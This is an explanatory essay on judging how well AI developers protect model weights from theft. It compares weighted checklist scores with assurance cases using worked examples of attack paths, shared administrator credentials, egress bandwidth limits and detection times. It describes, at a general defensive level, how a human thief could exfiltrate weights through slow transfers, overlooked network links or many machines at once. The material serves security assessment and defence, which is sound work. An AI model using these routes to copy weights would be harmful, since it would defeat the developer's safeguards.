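B fails five controls that lie on one path to the weights. It doesn't require multifactor login for remote access, separate its office network from the training cluster, or restrict who can direct the job scheduler. It also has no limit on outgoing traffic and no alarm for unusual reads from the weight store.

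A thief with a researcher's stolen password can log in to B's office network, reach the cluster and use the job scheduler to copy the checkpoints. The thief can then send the copies out at full speed without setting off an alarm. Both developers score 95%, but only B is vulnerable to this attack.

| Scoring rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share passed | 95% | 95% |
| 100 minus deductions, if A's failures cost one point each and B's cost five | 95 | 75 |
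| Minimum of all controls | Fail | Fail |
| Check whether each path has a working control | All listed paths blocked | One path open |

The weighted score ranks them correctly here, but it gives B the same score, 75, as a developer that fails five equally important controls on five different paths. That developer is in a much better position than B if each path still has other working controls.

Changing how many points each control is worth can't solve this in general. Suppose 25 controls form a five-by-five grid, and each row contains the controls on one path to the weights. If every control in a row fails, that path is open, but if every control in a column fails, each path still has four working controls. The rows and columns contain the same 25 controls, so the average row and the average column are worth the same number of points. However the points are assigned, failing some column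 must therefore lose at least as many points as failing some row.

A rule that follows the paths avoids this problem:

*S* = min over paths of (max grade among the controls on that path)

The highest grade on a path shows the strongest control an attacker would meet there, and the path where that grade is lowest counts as the easiest. This rule is reliable only if the list of paths is complete, and it doesn't count the extra protection from having several good controls on the same path.

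RAND's table of controls for model weights doesn't contain enough information to work out the paths, because 16 of its 19 controls share the broad label "Model Theft".

### Three layers and one shared credential

Suppose three layers on one path each stop 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose one administrator's credential can switch off all three layers, and attackers have it in 5% of attempts. In the other 95%, the layers work independently as before:

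0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

About 51 times as many attempts now succeed. An assessor who tests each layer separately might hardly notice, because each still stops 85.5% of attempts overall. All three layers could pass their audits and contribute full points to the score.

Adding a fourth layer that the same credential can switch off barely helps, since about 5.0% of attempts would still get through. Protecting the credential helps much more, because if attackers had it in only 1% of attempts, the original three layers would let through about 1.1%. A developer choosing between these improvements needs to know what the layers share, which a list of passes doesn't show.

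### Building an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a specific security claim and divides it into sub-claims. The developer provides evidence for each sub-claim and states the assumptions that could make the argument fail if they are false. Some AI developers already use a similar document, called a safety case, for other decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's earlier evidence, Google DeepMind's framework includes reviewing a safety case before the company releases a model.

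A developer might claim that "an OC3 attacker cannot copy the weights unnoticed", where OC3 covers crime syndicates, corporate spies and insiders. The developer first has to make this claim precise. For example, "the weights" might mean the checkpoints of one unreleased two-terabyte model at one training site, and "unnoticed" might mean that the thief obtains a usable copy before the security team can stop the transfer.

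Each of these five sub-claims has to be true for the argument to work:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is | Training logs compared with storage records, and a search of the network | Nobody made an offline copy earlier |
| All routes out together carry at most 10 Mbit/s | A survey of connections, outside measurements and test transfers | The thief can't shrink the model below a quarter of its size |
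| The security team notices a transfer within 24 hours | Unannounced transfers of dummy files at different speeds | A real thief would use similar methods |
| Staff can stop the transfer within another 12 hours | Drills at night and during major training runs | Managers will interrupt an expensive run |
| No single person can disable both the limit and the alarms | A search of direct and indirect permissions, and attempts from staff accounts | No two insiders are working together |

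The last sub-claim addresses the shared credential problem, but its assumption restricts the claim. If the developer believes an OC3 group could recruit two administrators, the developer has to change its controls or admit that the claim doesn't cover this attack.

The sub-claims let readers see where the argument is weak. A clean record from the night drills can't compensate for an unknown backup, whereas in a weighted score it might. The argument as a whole can also be less certain than any single sub-claim. If each of the five sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77% if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they aren't. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would rarely have enough evidence to calculate them.

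### How much time an outgoing limit buys

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 100 Gbit/s, a thief can copy it in 160 seconds, which leaves almost no time to respond. At 10 Mbit/s, copying it takes about 18.5 days. The limit helps if

size of a usable copy / total speed of all routes > time to notice + time to stop

In the example, the developer takes up to 36 hours to notice and stop the transfer. At 10 Mbit/s, the thief can copy about 162 gigabytes in that time, or 8% of the model. Even if the thief first compressed the model to a quarter of its size, copying it would take about 4.6 days, so the developer would still have time to stop it.

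A thief might send data slowly to avoid attention. At 1 Mbit/s, the full copy takes about 185 days. The alarms therefore have to track outgoing data over months as well as look for sudden increases. Otherwise, the 24-hour detection claim would hold only for fast transfers.

The calculation is useless if the limit covers only the main internet connection. A forgotten management link at 1 Gbit/s would let the thief copy the full model in about 4.4 hours. Speeds across routes also add up, so ten links limited to 10 Mbit/s each could carry the model out in under two days.

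To show that the limit covers every route, the developer needs both the limiting device's settings and evidence from outside the device. An auditor could trace every cable from the site boundary and check that each leads to an approved device. The survey should include links for management, backups, building systems and the cloud supplier's support staff. A scan for wireless equipment would help find routes that don't use a cable.

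The auditor should then measure traffic on the far side of each limit and compare it with the device's own records. Test programs can try to send dummy data from training machines, storage servers and management systems through every route at once. These tests should include less obvious routes, such as the queries computers use to look up internet addresses. If the total traffic exceeds 10 Mbit/s, the sub-claim is false.

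The auditor also needs to know what happens when something changes. If the limiting device loses power, traffic should stop instead of bypassing it. Raising the limit should require two people and leave a record that neither can erase. The developer should repeat the tests after adding a link or replacing network equipment, because the earlier survey didn't cover the change.

Network measurements don't cover someone carrying a disk out of the building. For that route, the evidence might include blocked ports, searches at the exit, records of every disk and witnessed destruction of old ones. If the developer leaves out physical theft, it should narrow the main claim to copying over a network.

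### Separate cases for training and serving

A training site can often work with little outgoing data, such as results, error messages and short reports, so a strict limit on that data is practical. But researchers frequently change the code, and many people may have a reason to start jobs that read checkpoints. The assurance case for training therefore has to cover insiders and permissions in particular detail.

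The finished model also has to leave the training site, and an ordinary release would take 18.5 days under a limit of 10 Mbit/s. The developer will probably want a faster release route, which then becomes one of the most important parts of the case. Evidence could include two-person approval, a fixed destination and a connection that staff activate only for a release. If training spans several buildings, the protected boundary also has to include the fast links between them, and the case has to cover every building.

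On serving machines, the model and most of the code can stay fixed for weeks. Fewer people need to change anything, so the developer can restrict access more tightly. The machines need to receive the weights but should never have to send them back, so the developer can limit outgoing data much more strictly than incoming data.

Limiting outbound data is difficult because of the volume of legitimate answers. At four bytes per token, 10 Mbit/s is enough for about 312,500 tokens a second, before counting technical overhead, images or video, and a large service may need more. The developer also has to consider the combined speed of all the machines an attacker could control. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s on each machine, one machine would need 185 days to send out the model, but 100 machines, each sending a different part, would need less than two days.

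A serving fleet also has copies of the weights in more places, often on suppliers' premises, and the case needs evidence from each place. Model distillation and tampering don't involve copying the weights, so each needs its own claim.

### Comparing the two approaches

Scores are quick to use and easy to compare. A customer with 200 suppliers can rank them in an afternoon but can't realistically read 200 assurance cases. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) could report in a few lines the institute's ranking and which companies had moved up or down. A fixed rule also makes it harder for a company to argue for a better result. If the rule deducts five points for missing multifactor login, the company can't regain them with a persuasive explanation.

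Scores can also protect a weak regulator or a small customer. Judging an assurance case takes expertise, and a large developer has the resources to write a long and impressive one. An assessor who finds the argument unconvincing may struggle to say exactly where it fails. With a fixed score, both sides can at least check the same findings and arithmetic.

Assurance cases are more useful for deciding whether a particular attacker could steal a particular model. They show how controls depend on each other and which assumptions matter. They also take considerable work, because specialists have to understand the system, collect evidence and update the argument whenever the system changes. The full case may contain information that would help an attacker, so most readers might see only a summary.

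The strongest objection is confirmation bias, since people who set out to support a claim tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that a widespread assumption the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. A developer that has never detected a theft could likewise assume that its weight store is secure.

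A separate team can reduce this bias by trying to disprove the case. Its members should have enough access to search for missing copies, routes and shared permissions, and their pay shouldn't depend on approving the claim. The developer should also decide in advance what would disprove each sub-claim. For example, if it decides that any test sending out more than 10 Mbit/s would disprove a sub-claim, it can't later keep that sub-claim by dismissing such a result as unusual.

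Scores can be biased too, because someone chooses the controls, points and scope. A company that helps make those choices can favour its own strengths, and readers may not think to look for bias in the scoring rules.

### When a score works as a filter

A score is a sound way to screen suppliers when every control it counts is necessary for the purpose, the assessors use the same rule and comparable scopes, and someone checks enough of the evidence. A customer could reasonably reject suppliers that lack multifactor login, recent security updates or an inventory of sensitive systems before examining the remaining suppliers in detail. The customer also doesn't need an assurance case to reject a company whose store of model weights is open to the internet.

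The filter should allow for equivalent protection. DoD treats an alternative measure as meeting a requirement if its chief information officer has judged it equally effective. A customer could do the same, but the developer should have to prove the equivalence.

Customers should also set minimum requirements for critical controls instead of relying only on the total. With a pass mark of 90 out of 100, both A and B would qualify, but B would fail if the customer also required a separate training network and an alarm on the weight store.

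Some filters require only that a score exists. *NIST Requirement Notice*, a US government notice for grant recipients, requires organisations covered by its security rules to have an assessment no more than three years old, and a self-assessment is enough. This can exclude organisations that have never examined their controls, but DoD's method gives a self-assessed score only low confidence. The score may also be out of date, because an AI developer's access permissions can change many times in three years.

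Customers should look more closely at suppliers that pass the filter and will hold the most valuable assets. A customer might use scores to reduce 200 suppliers to 20, then ask for assurance cases only from the two or three that will hold model weights. For those few, it should see the list of failed controls and the paths to the weights, since a score of 95 could belong to either A or B.
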